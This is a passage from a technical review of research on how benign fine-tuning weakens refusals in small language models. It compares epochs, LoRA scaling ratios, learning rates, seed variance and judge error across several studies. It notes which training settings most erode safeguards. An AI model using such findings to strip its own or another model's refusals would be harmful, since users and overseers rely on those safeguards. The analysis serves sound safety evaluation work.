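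When one epoch leaves a model's safety unchanged, as it did for Gemma-3-4B fine-tuned and tested in English, more training might still change it.

Hawkins and colleagues come close to this argument in an appendix, writing that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo most of the alignment of models such as Gemma-3-1B and the Llama-3.2 pair. "Most" is hard to check because this study, unlike the 2024 one, did not test the models in their pretrained state and so did not measure how much alignment there was to lose. Llama-3.2-1B tuned in English rose only 3.9 points, from 34.5% to 38.4%.

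In the main text they give a different reason for concentrating on the one-epoch models, which is that the safety effects are "most acute" there. This differs from choosing one epoch as the least training that produces the effects, in which case longer training might well make them stronger. If the effects peak at one epoch, the results are close to the worst that this training recipe does, and a developer who trains for three epochs should not expect a higher rate. However, the team tested nothing shorter than one epoch, so the real peak may come earlier.

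### Three epochs and five

The three-epoch runs only partly support the description "most acute." On the English test, compliance rates were often about the same after three epochs as after one. In those cases, most of the change had therefore happened by the end of the first epoch, and two more epochs neither increased nor reversed it.

On the local tests, many models complied less after three epochs than after one. Qwen3-0.6B is the clearest case, and other models showed the same pattern in some languages. Hawkins and colleagues think longer training made the models less capable. Qi and colleagues similarly attributed the decline in GPT-3.5 to overfitting. In both cases, the models may instead have started to refuse more often.

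The team tried five epochs only in limited settings, where compliance frequently fell to zero. They interpreted this as capability collapse, but a model that refuses all 440 requests would also score zero. Collapse is still the more plausible explanation, because the training data contained nothing about safety and so no examples of refusing harmful requests. The paper doesn't report capability scores for the five-epoch models, which would help distinguish collapse from refusal.

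Five epochs do not always lead to this. The models here had seen 5,000 examples by that point, counting repeats. The Llama-2 model that Qi and colleagues trained for five epochs on Alpaca had seen about 250,000, and it still fully carried out 13.0% of harmful requests. The comparison is loose because that model was larger and they trained all its weights, but it suggests that the strength of the training mattered more than the number of passes.

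### Was one epoch a minimal amount of training?

The main experiment used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a LoRA scaling ratio of 8, which gives the effective rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Hawkins and colleagues chose this strong setting so that the models would adapt from only 1,000 examples and the safety risks would show. To check whether the setting had caused the effect, they repeated part of the experiment with a ratio of 2. The table gives compliance rates after one epoch, averaged over three seeds.

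| Model | Training language | English test: before | Ratio 2 | Ratio 8 | Local test: before | Ratio 2 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% | – | – | – |
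| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

The effect survives gentler training, but its size depends heavily on the ratio, even among models trained for one epoch. With English data, Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose by 13.9 points at ratio 2 and by 35.3 at ratio 8, although both models saw the same 1,000 examples once. With Portuguese data, compliance on the English test rose by 6.6 points at ratio 2 and by 41.8 at ratio 8, about six times as much.

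At ratio 2, one epoch of tuning in English seriously weakened one small model but barely changed another, Llama-3.2-1B, which went from 34.5% to 35.0%, or about two more requests out of 440. Hawkins and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that all the models changed significantly at this ratio.

The local results follow no simple rule. For Gemma in Hindi and Llama in Portuguese, the gentler setting did as much damage as the stronger one. For Llama in Hindi, compliance rose slightly at ratio 2 but fell well below its original level at ratio 8. Someone who tested only ratio 8 would conclude that Hindi data had made the model safer in Hindi.

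Gentler training lowered Qwen's compliance less for Hindi, but on the English test, the compliance of the models tuned in English and Portuguese fell slightly further at ratio 2 than at the stronger ratio 8. This makes it harder to attribute the drop to overly strong training alone. Either this very small model deteriorates even under gentle training, or something other than deterioration also lowers its compliance.

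Whether a ratio of 8 is unusually strong depends on the standard. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a comparison of LoRA variants, lists several published methods that all use a ratio of 1 or 2. By that convention, the main experiment was four to eight times as strong as usual at the same learning rate. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that the conventional ratio is too low. In its experiments, with learning rates typical of full fine-tuning, models fitted their task best when alpha was at least 256, which at rank 32 means a ratio of at least 8. Those experiments measured how well models predicted held-out text and did not test safety. A developer who followed this advice to get a better model could end up close to the setting that did the most damage to Gemma-3-1B.

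The ratio alpha/r is also a weaker guide to the strength of training than it seems. When Thinking Machines held alpha at 32 and varied the rank, early training went almost identically at every rank, despite the different ratios. This suggests that a ratio of 8 is a fairly ordinary setting at rank 4, where alpha is 32, and a very strong one at rank 64, where alpha is 512. The 2026 study reports the ratio but not the rank. Its comparison between ratios 2 and 8 is still informative, because at any fixed rank, going from 2 to 8 quadruples alpha.

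The effective learning rate is an approximation too. One step changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA, so the weights of the whole model change by

(alpha/r) × (B·ΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA)

Under Adam, ΔA and ΔB are each roughly proportional to the learning rate. The first two terms therefore grow with alpha times the learning rate, as the effective rate reflects, while the last term grows with alpha times the square of the learning rate. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* treats the last term as a source of instability because nothing ensures that it moves the model towards the training answers. A ratio of 8 at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a ratio of 1 at 4 × 10⁻⁴ have the same effective rate, but at the same rank the unstable term is eight times as large in the second case. The effective rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is therefore a fair guide to how fast these models learned, but it overstates how unstable their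 training was.

To see whether larger models react in the same way, Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the 8- and 14-billion-weight Qwen models on the English and Hindi data at ratio 2. They used the gentler setting, which they describe as "minimal amounts of LoRA tuning". The Llama model again became more compliant on the English test, this time more after English data than after Hindi. The Qwen models again became less compliant. Gentle training is unlikely to have broken a model with 14 billion weights, so collapse probably does not explain every fall in compliance in the Qwen family.

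## Five seeds and five epochs: what repetition adds

Qi and colleagues published one result for each number of epochs, and Hawkins and colleagues averaged over three seeds, so neither study shows how much of a change between one epoch and five could be chance. Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, studied this in a paper for a workshop on language-model security in Vienna in August 2025. They repeated the same training runs and tests, changing only details that should not matter, and measured how much the results varied.

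### The design

The group chose two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained each with LoRA on the cleaned Dolly set and on the Alpaca sample of the same size, saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs. To save memory, they loaded the models with weights rounded to 4 bits. The paper doesn't give the LoRA rank or the scaling ratio.

Fraser and colleagues count 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. The main experiment accounts for 100 of them:

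2 models × 2 datasets × 5 seeds × 5 epochs = 100

The other 50 fit a control experiment on the Llama model alone, with two datasets, five seeds and five epochs. The group tested the models on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and repeated some of the 0.7 tests five times, which made 432 sets of answers in all. The SORRY-Bench judge labelled the answers. The paper's "harmfulness score" is a compliance rate, the share of requests fulfilled.

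### Which versions did they start from?

The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to versions without "Instruct" in their names. The description on Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* page covers the whole model family, but the sample code has the model continue the phrase "The key to life is". Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* has a similar example and mentions the Instruct model separately, as a demonstration of what fine-tuning can do with the base model. Both links therefore lead to pretrained models that were not trained as assistants. Either the links or the paper's description must be wrong, and it is unclear from the paper which.

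This matters because a pretrained model has no trained refusals to lose. When asked for something harmful, it may continue the text with another question or an unrelated remark, which a judge will not count as compliance. Fine-tuning on Dolly would then raise the compliance rate just by teaching the model to answer instructions, and the graph would look much like one showing a loss of safeguards.

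Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the Llama runs did start from the pretrained version. Hawkins and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the same requests at the same temperature. After one epoch in English, Portuguese or Hindi, it complied with 38% to 51% of the English requests. The Llama model in the Canadian study reached 73% to 82% after four epochs on Dolly, but it had trained on far more examples, which might also explain the gap.

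The distinction matters less for Mistral, because neither version had many safeguards to lose. Mistral AI's documentation page *Model weights* describes both its open pretrained and instruction-tuned models as "not tuned for safety". In a 2026 paper that shares three authors with the 2025 paper, Vishnubhotla and colleagues state explicitly that they began from the instruction-tuned versions. The 2025 results are still good evidence about how much scores vary between repeated runs, but they need more caution as evidence about lost safeguards.

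### Five epochs, with new answers and with the model's own

In all four combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more harmful requests than the original models. With further epochs, the compliance rate either rose again or stayed at its new level, whereas GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate had fallen back in 2023.

Fraser and colleagues used Perspective API, Google's tool for detecting toxic text, to score the models' answers to the hate-speech requests they fulfilled after training on Dolly. As training went on, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and the most toxic ones became much more so. Llama fulfilled more requests, but the average toxicity of its answers changed little.

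An appendix reports the opposite result for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The group fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service for five epochs, and the resulting models complied with fewer requests than the original. The service kept only the checkpoints from the third, fourth and fifth epochs, so the effect of one epoch is unknown. Its log also listed a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the company released each model. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model answers. If so, little can be learned from these results about the effect of the training itself. Cost helps explain why repetition is rare. One run on Dolly cost $37.95, so the group repeated only the Alpaca runs, at $17.42 each.

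The control experiment tested whether the damage comes from the data or from the procedure. The group kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, had Llama-3.2-1B answer them, and fine-tuned the same model on its own answers. As before, they rounded the weights, added LoRA matrices and trained for more than a thousand steps. The compliance rate ended far below that of the models trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it was below its starting level after one epoch and slightly above it at the end.

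A short piece of mathematics explains why training on one's own output should do so little. Write p(a | u; θ) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer a to question u. Training on an answer moves the weights along the gradient ∇ log p, the direction that makes that answer more likely. Averaged over the model's own answers, these pushes cancel:

Σₐ p(a | u; θ) ∇ log p(a | u; θ) = ∇ Σₐ p(a | u; θ) = ∇ 1 = 0

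When a model is trained on its own answers, the gradients cancel on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1 and a constant has no gradient. The cancellation is exact only at the first step, and only if the answers are random samples at temperature 1. After that, the model changes while the stored answers stay the same, and several epochs on one fixed sample can make those particular answers more likely. This may be why safety declined slightly late in the run.

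Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content, more than the mechanics of fine-tuning, causes the loss. The control makes it unlikely that rounding or LoRA is the cause. But it can't separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of how far the weights move, because training a model on its own answers should move them very little. Measuring parameter drift in both experiments would have helped.

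### Where the spread comes from

A compliance rate can vary because of the training seed, chance in generating the answers, the choice of test requests, and errors by the judge. Repeating different parts of the experiment shows the separate effects of the first two.

| What the researcher repeats | Training seed | Chance in answering | Test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of one checkpoint at temperature 0.7 | Fixed | Varies | Fixed |
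| Training with new seeds, tests at temperature 0 | Varies | Removed | Fixed |
| Training with new seeds, tests at temperature 0.7 | Varies | Varies | Fixed |

Fraser and colleagues did all three. When they tested one checkpoint five times at 0.7, the compliance rate varied enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on which test they ran. When asked to insult Asian students, the model rebuked the user in one answer and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

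Fine-tuned checkpoints varied more from test to test than the original models did. If the model fulfils request i with probability qᵢ, the variance from generating answers to N requests is

(1/N²) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

A request that the model always refuses or always fulfils adds nothing to this sum, and one that it fulfils half the time adds the most. If fine-tuning made the model fulfil about half the time requests it had firmly refused, it would therefore raise the average and make the test less repeatable. The paper doesn't report the rates for individual requests that would confirm this.

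At temperature 0 the same checkpoint should give the same answers every time, so any difference between five runs comes from the training seed. But temperature 0 measures something slightly different from temperature 0.7. The Llama models complied more often on average at 0.7 than at 0, although the ranges from the five seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one run might have found the reverse. Mistral showed no clear difference. If users will run the model at 0.7, averaging many answers at that temperature is the better way to remove sampling noise because, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, it leaves the expected score unchanged.

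The training seed matters in other safety tests too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) safety-trained small models and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. The safety-training seed, which set only the order of the examples, accounted for about a fifth of the variance in how often the models complied.

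None of the repetitions in the table reveals the error from the choice of requests, because every checkpoint faces the same 440. Another list of 440, equally well made, would have given a somewhat different rate. For one model, Wang divides the variance as follows:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

If the compliance rate is p, the total variance for N independent requests is p(1 − p)/N. At a rate of 77% on 440 requests, the standard deviation is 2.0 percentage points. The noise from generating answers can't exceed this, because it is one of the two parts of the total variance. The formula assumes that the requests are unrelated, but SORRY-Bench groups its requests by topic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) includes a correction for questions that come in related groups.

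Judge error is the hardest to isolate. The SORRY-Bench judge runs at temperature 0, so it gives the same answer the same label every time, and running it again will not expose a mistake. Only human labels can expose one, and people also disagree. In the jailbreak study, two authors independently labelled 1,200 answers as refusals or not, and their kappa was 0.65.

### How much three or five seeds can settle

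The widest spread Fraser and colleagues report is for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where the compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. They attribute the gap to the seed, but the example follows their discussion of tests at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap probably also reflects random variation in the model's answers.

Five values from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average. A range of 9 points therefore implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of n seeds is

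average ± t × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation estimated from the runs, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. The table assumes s is 3.9 points throughout. Its last column gives the 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of s.

| Seeds | t | 95% interval for the average | True spread, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±9.7 points | 0.5 to 6.3 times |
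| 5 | 2.78 | ±4.8 points | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±2.8 points | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 15 | 2.14 | ±2.2 points | 0.7 to 1.6 times |

Going from three seeds to five halves the interval, mostly because five runs give a better estimate of the spread. If a researcher already knew that the standard deviation was 3.9 points, three seeds would be enough for an interval of ±4.4. If the researcher has to estimate it from those three runs, the true value could plausibly be half the estimate or six times as large.

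These are worst-case figures, because the 9-point range is the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at that temperature. Even so, the calculation is a useful check on the three-seed results of Hawkins and colleagues. Gemma-3-1B's rise of 35.3 points after one epoch in English is far larger than differences between seeds could produce, but Llama-3.2-1B's rise of 3.9 points is small enough that the choice of seed could explain it.

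The assumption of a normal distribution may fail too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, using LoRA for one epoch with three different seeds. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They suspected an occasional training failure more than ordinary scatter, because the low-scoring model also ignored the requested answer format in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Someone who ran only the first and third seeds would have seen a difference of 0.2 points and thought that the training had almost no noise. The test measured accuracy, not safety, but nothing suggests that a bad run couldn't affect refusals too.

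To plan such experiments, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of seeds needed on each side of a comparison:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

The formula gives the number of seeds per side needed for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, when the standard deviation between seeds is σ. If σ is 3.9 points, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 4 seeds per side, 5 points takes 13, and 2 points takes about 80. The formula somewhat underestimates the seeds needed when the number is small.

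Few researchers can do that. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) used up to 15 seeds per condition, but with models of only 400 million weights. It also cites a simulation in which researchers who compared one run per condition would report a false improvement about one time in ten and miss three in four real ones. Using a single seed is still common. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) describes a survey of 85 papers on language processing, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

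Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five models against five runs of one model. The better choice depends on the claim. When Hawkins and colleagues tuned models in Hindi for one epoch, English compliance rose by 47 points in one model and fell by 47 in another, so we would learn little about models in general from a study of a single model, however many seeds it used. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing one epoch with five, where the differences may be a few points.

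### Did harmfulness really fall in 2023?

Qi and colleagues reported a decline between one and five epochs, based on one figure per setting from 330 requests at temperature 0. Temperature 0 removes randomness from the model's answers, but the figures could still vary with the choice of requests and the training seed.

Llama-2's drop of 3.1 points, from 16.1% to 13.0%, is smaller than the noise from the choice of requests. If the two rates came from independent lists of requests, the 95% margin for their difference would be about ±5.4 points. GPT-3.5's drop of 8.8 points, from 31.8% to 23.0%, exceeds its margin of ±6.8 points.

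Both models faced the same requests at every stage, so a more sensitive test can compare the verdicts on each request and count only those that switched. Llama-2 had ten fewer top scores after five epochs than after one. By an exact test, that net fall is significant at the 5% level only if no more than 20 verdicts switched, for example 15 from harmful to safe and 5 the other way. Qi and colleagues published only totals, so the number of switches is unknown.

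Evidence from other tasks suggests that 20 switched verdicts would be few. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds and compared its answers question by question. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, average accuracy barely changed between seeds, yet two runs typically disagreed on 5% of the answers. On a test of word meanings, they disagreed on 21%. At those rates, 17 to 69 of 330 verdicts would switch even without any real trend.

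GPT-3.5's total fell by 29, from 105 to 76. The drop is statistically significant no matter which verdicts switched, because at most 181 could have. The choice of requests therefore doesn't explain it. The random seed still might, if the figures come from separate training runs. A standard deviation between seeds of only 2 points would widen the margin of error to ±8.8 points, as large as the drop.

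*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a competition entry, includes a trend of this kind. With one seed, results seemed to improve steadily as the training set grew to 2,600 examples, and for one of the steps the confidence interval over test items excluded zero. With three new seeds, the averages were flat. An interval computed over test items accounts only for the choice of items, so it can exclude zero for a single run even when the result doesn't repeat with other seeds.

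### Following one run through its epochs

Checkpoints from a single run make a better comparison than separate runs of different lengths. Let A be the compliance rate after one epoch and B the rate after five. The variance of the change is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when a run that is above average at one stage tends to be above average at the other. Separate runs with unrelated seeds have no covariance. Checkpoints from the same run share their starting values and the order of the early examples, so whatever raised the rate after one epoch may still be raising it after five. Subtracting one rate from the other removes that shared effect.

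Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 3.9 points at both stages and the correlation between the stages is 0.8. With five seeds, the 95% interval for the average change is then about ±3.1 points, compared with ±5.7 for ten separate runs, five of each length. Measuring the same runs at both stages also takes less compute, because every five-epoch run passes through its first epoch anyway. The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. Fraser and colleagues had the data to calculate the real one but published the lowest and highest rates at each epoch instead. Those ranges can overlap heavily even if the rate rose in all five runs.

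If the rate were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, all five runs would move in the same direction one time in 16, or 6.25%. Their agreement alone therefore misses the conventional 5% threshold, and any stronger evidence has to come from the sizes of the changes. Alderete and colleagues note that the absence of a significant difference does not show that there is none. To establish that the rate "remains constant" after the first epoch, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a change counts as none, then show that the whole 90% interval lies within that margin.

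Pairing helps with the test requests too, since the same ones tend to be easy or hard for successive checkpoints to refuse. Chang and colleagues found that two of the jailbreak-tested models, which shared a pretraining run but had different post-training seeds, complied with almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correcting for chance in the answers. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning, seeds caused about as much variation as the choice of test items, and that comparing models item by item revealed differences that three-seed averages could not.

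Wang observes that a curve of compliance against epochs uses the same questions at every point, so a smooth curve is not evidence that other questions would produce the same trend. This hardly mattered in his coding example, because the choice of questions contributed about a sixth as much uncertainty as the variation in the models' answers. The ratio could be different for refusals and would need to be measured.

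Many training programs gradually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so the first checkpoint of a five-epoch run may differ from the final checkpoint of a run planned for one epoch. Comparing the first checkpoint with later ones shows the effect of continued training, but a developer who means to stop after one epoch needs results from a run planned for that length.

### What averaging leaves in place

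More seeds shrink random error and leave systematic error untouched. Suppose a judge recognises a share s of the answers that really comply and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. If the true compliance rate is c, the measured rate is

f + c(s − f)

With s at 90% and f at 5%, a true rise from 40% to 80% appears as a rise from 39% to 73%. The measured change is too small by the same factor in every run, so averaging over a hundred seeds would still give a rise of 34 points instead of 40. But the direction of the change is right as long as s and f stay constant.

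A safety classifier's errors may not stay constant as training continues. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on multiple-choice questions until it answered even harmful requests with a single character. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Runs with other seeds would probably have produced the same kind of replies and the same labelling errors, and their close agreement would have made the false rise in unsafe replies look well established.

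The choice of requests can also bias the result, apart from sampling noise. After the same group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the model's harmfulness rate was well below the original's on SORRY-Bench but above it on requests from another collection, BeaverTails. A confidence interval computed on one list can't be used to estimate the rate on the other.

The same limit applies to the training data and learning rate. Dolly and Alpaca are collections of general instructions, and the control experiment suggests that the answers in the data make a large difference, so the upward or level trend may not hold for code, medical notes or mathematics. All 20 runs in Fraser and colleagues' main experiment used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA by Thinking Machines' tenfold rule. At that rate, five epochs may have about the same effect as one epoch at a higher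 rate.

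## Learning rate: the 2025 case that the settings do the damage

Fraser and colleagues trained at a single learning rate, although Qi and colleagues had found in 2023 that raising the rate could double the harm from one epoch. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that earlier papers blamed on fine-tuning itself. They say developers who choose better settings can keep most of a model's refusals without adding safety data.

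### The search for better settings

The group fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which means adding up the gradients from several batches before taking one step. Accumulating 20 batches of 16 bases each step on 320 examples, so it works almost exactly like a larger batch. Their default was a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 16 examples per step. They added epochs when gentler settings slowed the learning.

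To measure safety, they counted how many answers to the 520 AdvBench requests contained no refusal phrase. They measured task quality with MT-Bench, using GPT-4o as the judge.

After training on Dolly with the default settings, Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 15.96% (83 requests). With the best settings the group found, the rate was 4.62% (24 requests), and the MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08% and the score from 4.98 to 4.67. These scores show only that quality stayed broadly similar, because another table in the paper gives 3.88 instead of 4.46 for what appears to be the same default Dolly model, a larger difference than the gain from changing the settings.

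Larger batches and more gradient accumulation also mean fewer steps per epoch. Kim and colleagues count about 14,400 examples in Dolly, so one epoch takes 900 steps with the default batch size of 16 and about 56 with a batch size of 256. Five epochs with the larger batches therefore take about 280 steps, less than a third of the 900 in one default epoch.

The paper presents 16% as the level of harm that earlier work had reported, but the match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence. Qi and colleagues measured 16.1% after training on Alpaca, using their own requests and a GPT-4 judge. Their Alpaca model reached only 5.2% on AdvBench with keyword matching, below the 8.08% that Kim and colleagues achieved by tuning the settings. The keyword lists and system prompts may have differed between the two studies, but so did the batch size, which was 128 in 2023. The comparison supports the claim that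 settings matter and suggests that the 2025 default settings were harsher than those Qi and colleagues used.

### Qwen and Phi

Kim and colleagues repeated the Dolly comparison with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3. The table below includes results on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that disguise harmful requests to get around refusals. The last column gives success on harmless prompts from the same collection, where higher is better.

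| Model | Settings | AdvBench | SafetyInstruct | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Default | 16.0% | 8.6% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Tuned | 4.6% | 5.0% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Default | 63.5% | 30.6% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Tuned | 13.3% | 6.2% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3 | Default | 49.0% | 14.9% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Phi-3 | Tuned | 18.3% | 2.0% | 65.7% | 77.6% |

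On AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful instructions, tuning the settings cut Qwen's unsafe answers from 330 to 69 (13% of the list) and Phi's from 255 to 95 (18%). Both improvements are much larger than Llama-2's. The table doesn't include results from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many of the remaining unsafe answers are due to fine-tuning. If Qwen and Phi originally refused nearly everything on the list, as Llama-2 did in 2023, good settings reduced the damage but didn't come close to preventing it.

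### Why more epochs can go with less harm

Kim and colleagues also revisit the 2023 finding that extra epochs change little. They accept it for high learning rates, where the model loses its safeguards early and the attack success rate then stays high. They report that at a lower learning rate, the attack success rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs, while the task score stayed at about 3.9.

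This comparison uses a high learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a lower one of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the group's own default, with runs of up to ten epochs. Qi and colleagues used the same lower rate when they compared one, three and five epochs for Llama-2, and they found almost no change until a small drop at the end. So the learning rate cannot explain why the measured rate nearly halved in one study and barely moved in the other. The two studies differed in their data, batch sizes, test requests and scoring, any of which might be responsible.

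Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 520. The nearest possible values are 15.58% for the first and 8.46% or 8.65% for the second, so the published figures may be misprints or averages.

Hawkins and colleagues attributed a similar fall in some of their models to lost capability. That explanation doesn't fit here, because keyword matching counts an incoherent answer as unsafe unless it contains a refusal phrase. If the model had become incoherent, its rate of unsafe answers would have risen.

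### How far the weights can move

A short calculation shows how learning rate and epochs combine. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, give the change in a weight at step t as

Δθₜ = −η × m/√v

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If the gradient is the same at every step, m/√v is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by exactly η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks towards zero while √v does not, so the weight hardly moves. The main case in which a weight moves by much more than η is when its gradient has long been zero and suddenly isn't. With the usual settings, it can then move by about three times η in one step.

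No weight can end up further from its starting value than the sum of its individual moves. Over T steps, this gives

|θ_T − θ₀| ≤ |Δθ₁| + … + |Δθ_T| ≲ η × T

Single steps can exceed the learning rate, but *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that the average step over a run cannot exceed it by much unless the size of the gradients changes a great deal. Kim and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam that can also shrink every weight slightly at each step, but they switched that feature off.

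The next table applies the limit to Dolly, assuming a constant learning rate.

| Epochs | Batch size | Learning rate | Steps | Most a weight can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 280 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 900 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,800 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 900 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,700 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9,000 | 0.180 |

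With the same data and batch size, one epoch at a high learning rate can move a weight further than E epochs at a low rate whenever the high rate is more than E times the low one. For example, 5 × 10⁻⁵ is 2.5 times 2 × 10⁻⁵, so one epoch at the higher rate can move a weight further than two epochs at the lower rate, but not as far as three.

This assumes that every step moves a weight in the same direction. If the directions were random, the distance a weight typically moves would grow with the square root of the number of steps. One epoch at the higher rate would then move it slightly further than six at the lower rate, because the rate is 2.5 times higher and the square root of six is about 2.45. Real training falls between these two cases.

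The limit also helps interpret the group's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, which used learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ down to 2 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest rate, one epoch with batches of 16 can move a weight by at most 0.00002. A model that stays safe after such training may do so because it has hardly changed.

### What movement cannot explain

Each additional epoch raises the limit on how far the weights can move from their original values, yet Kim and colleagues saw the attack success rate fall. If only that distance mattered, ten epochs should do at least as much harm as one, unless the weights moved back towards their starting values. The limit allows that, but nothing obvious in Dolly would cause it. The later steps may instead have moved the weights in a direction that made refusals more likely, or they may only have changed the wording of the answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that a lower learning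 rate lets the model settle in a more stable region, but they don't report how far the weights had moved at each epoch.

They do offer other evidence that distance matters. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to the weights, Llama-2 stopped refusing, while its task score declined slowly. Among their fine-tuned models, those whose weights changed more tended to have higher attack success rates. They link both results to the idea of a "safety basin", a region around the original weights within which a model keeps its safeguards.

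In one of their tests, changing the data lowered the attack success rate more than the search for better settings did, which limits how much either distance or settings can explain. They trained Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from Orca, a Microsoft collection of instructions with detailed answers, and the attack success rate was 0%. With 50,000 examples it was 0.19%, or one request. The smaller sample was close to Dolly in size, so the model could move about as far per epoch as in the Dolly run that ended at 15.96%.

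Later work casts more doubt on distance as an explanation. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, studied how fine-tuning makes models lose earlier abilities, including the ability to refuse harmful requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on questions from MMLU, once with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128, and once with 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16. The model from the first run lost 33.0 points on average across five other tests, two of them safety tests, while the model from the second gained 0.6. The second run had a fifth of the learning rate but eight times as many steps, so the limit on how far its weights could move in total was 1.6 times as high.

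Joshi and colleagues also tracked parameter drift, using three measures of distance. None noticeably separated the runs that badly damaged the model from those that did not. This fits poorly with the correlation that Kim and colleagues found, though the two groups measured different kinds of damage. The size of individual steps may matter in a way that total distance does not capture.

### Learning-rate schedules

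A schedule is a plan for lowering the learning rate during a training run. Many schedules also begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from near zero over the first steps. Because the rate changes, the limit on how far the weights can move is the sum of the learning rates at all the steps, instead of the learning rate times the number of steps.

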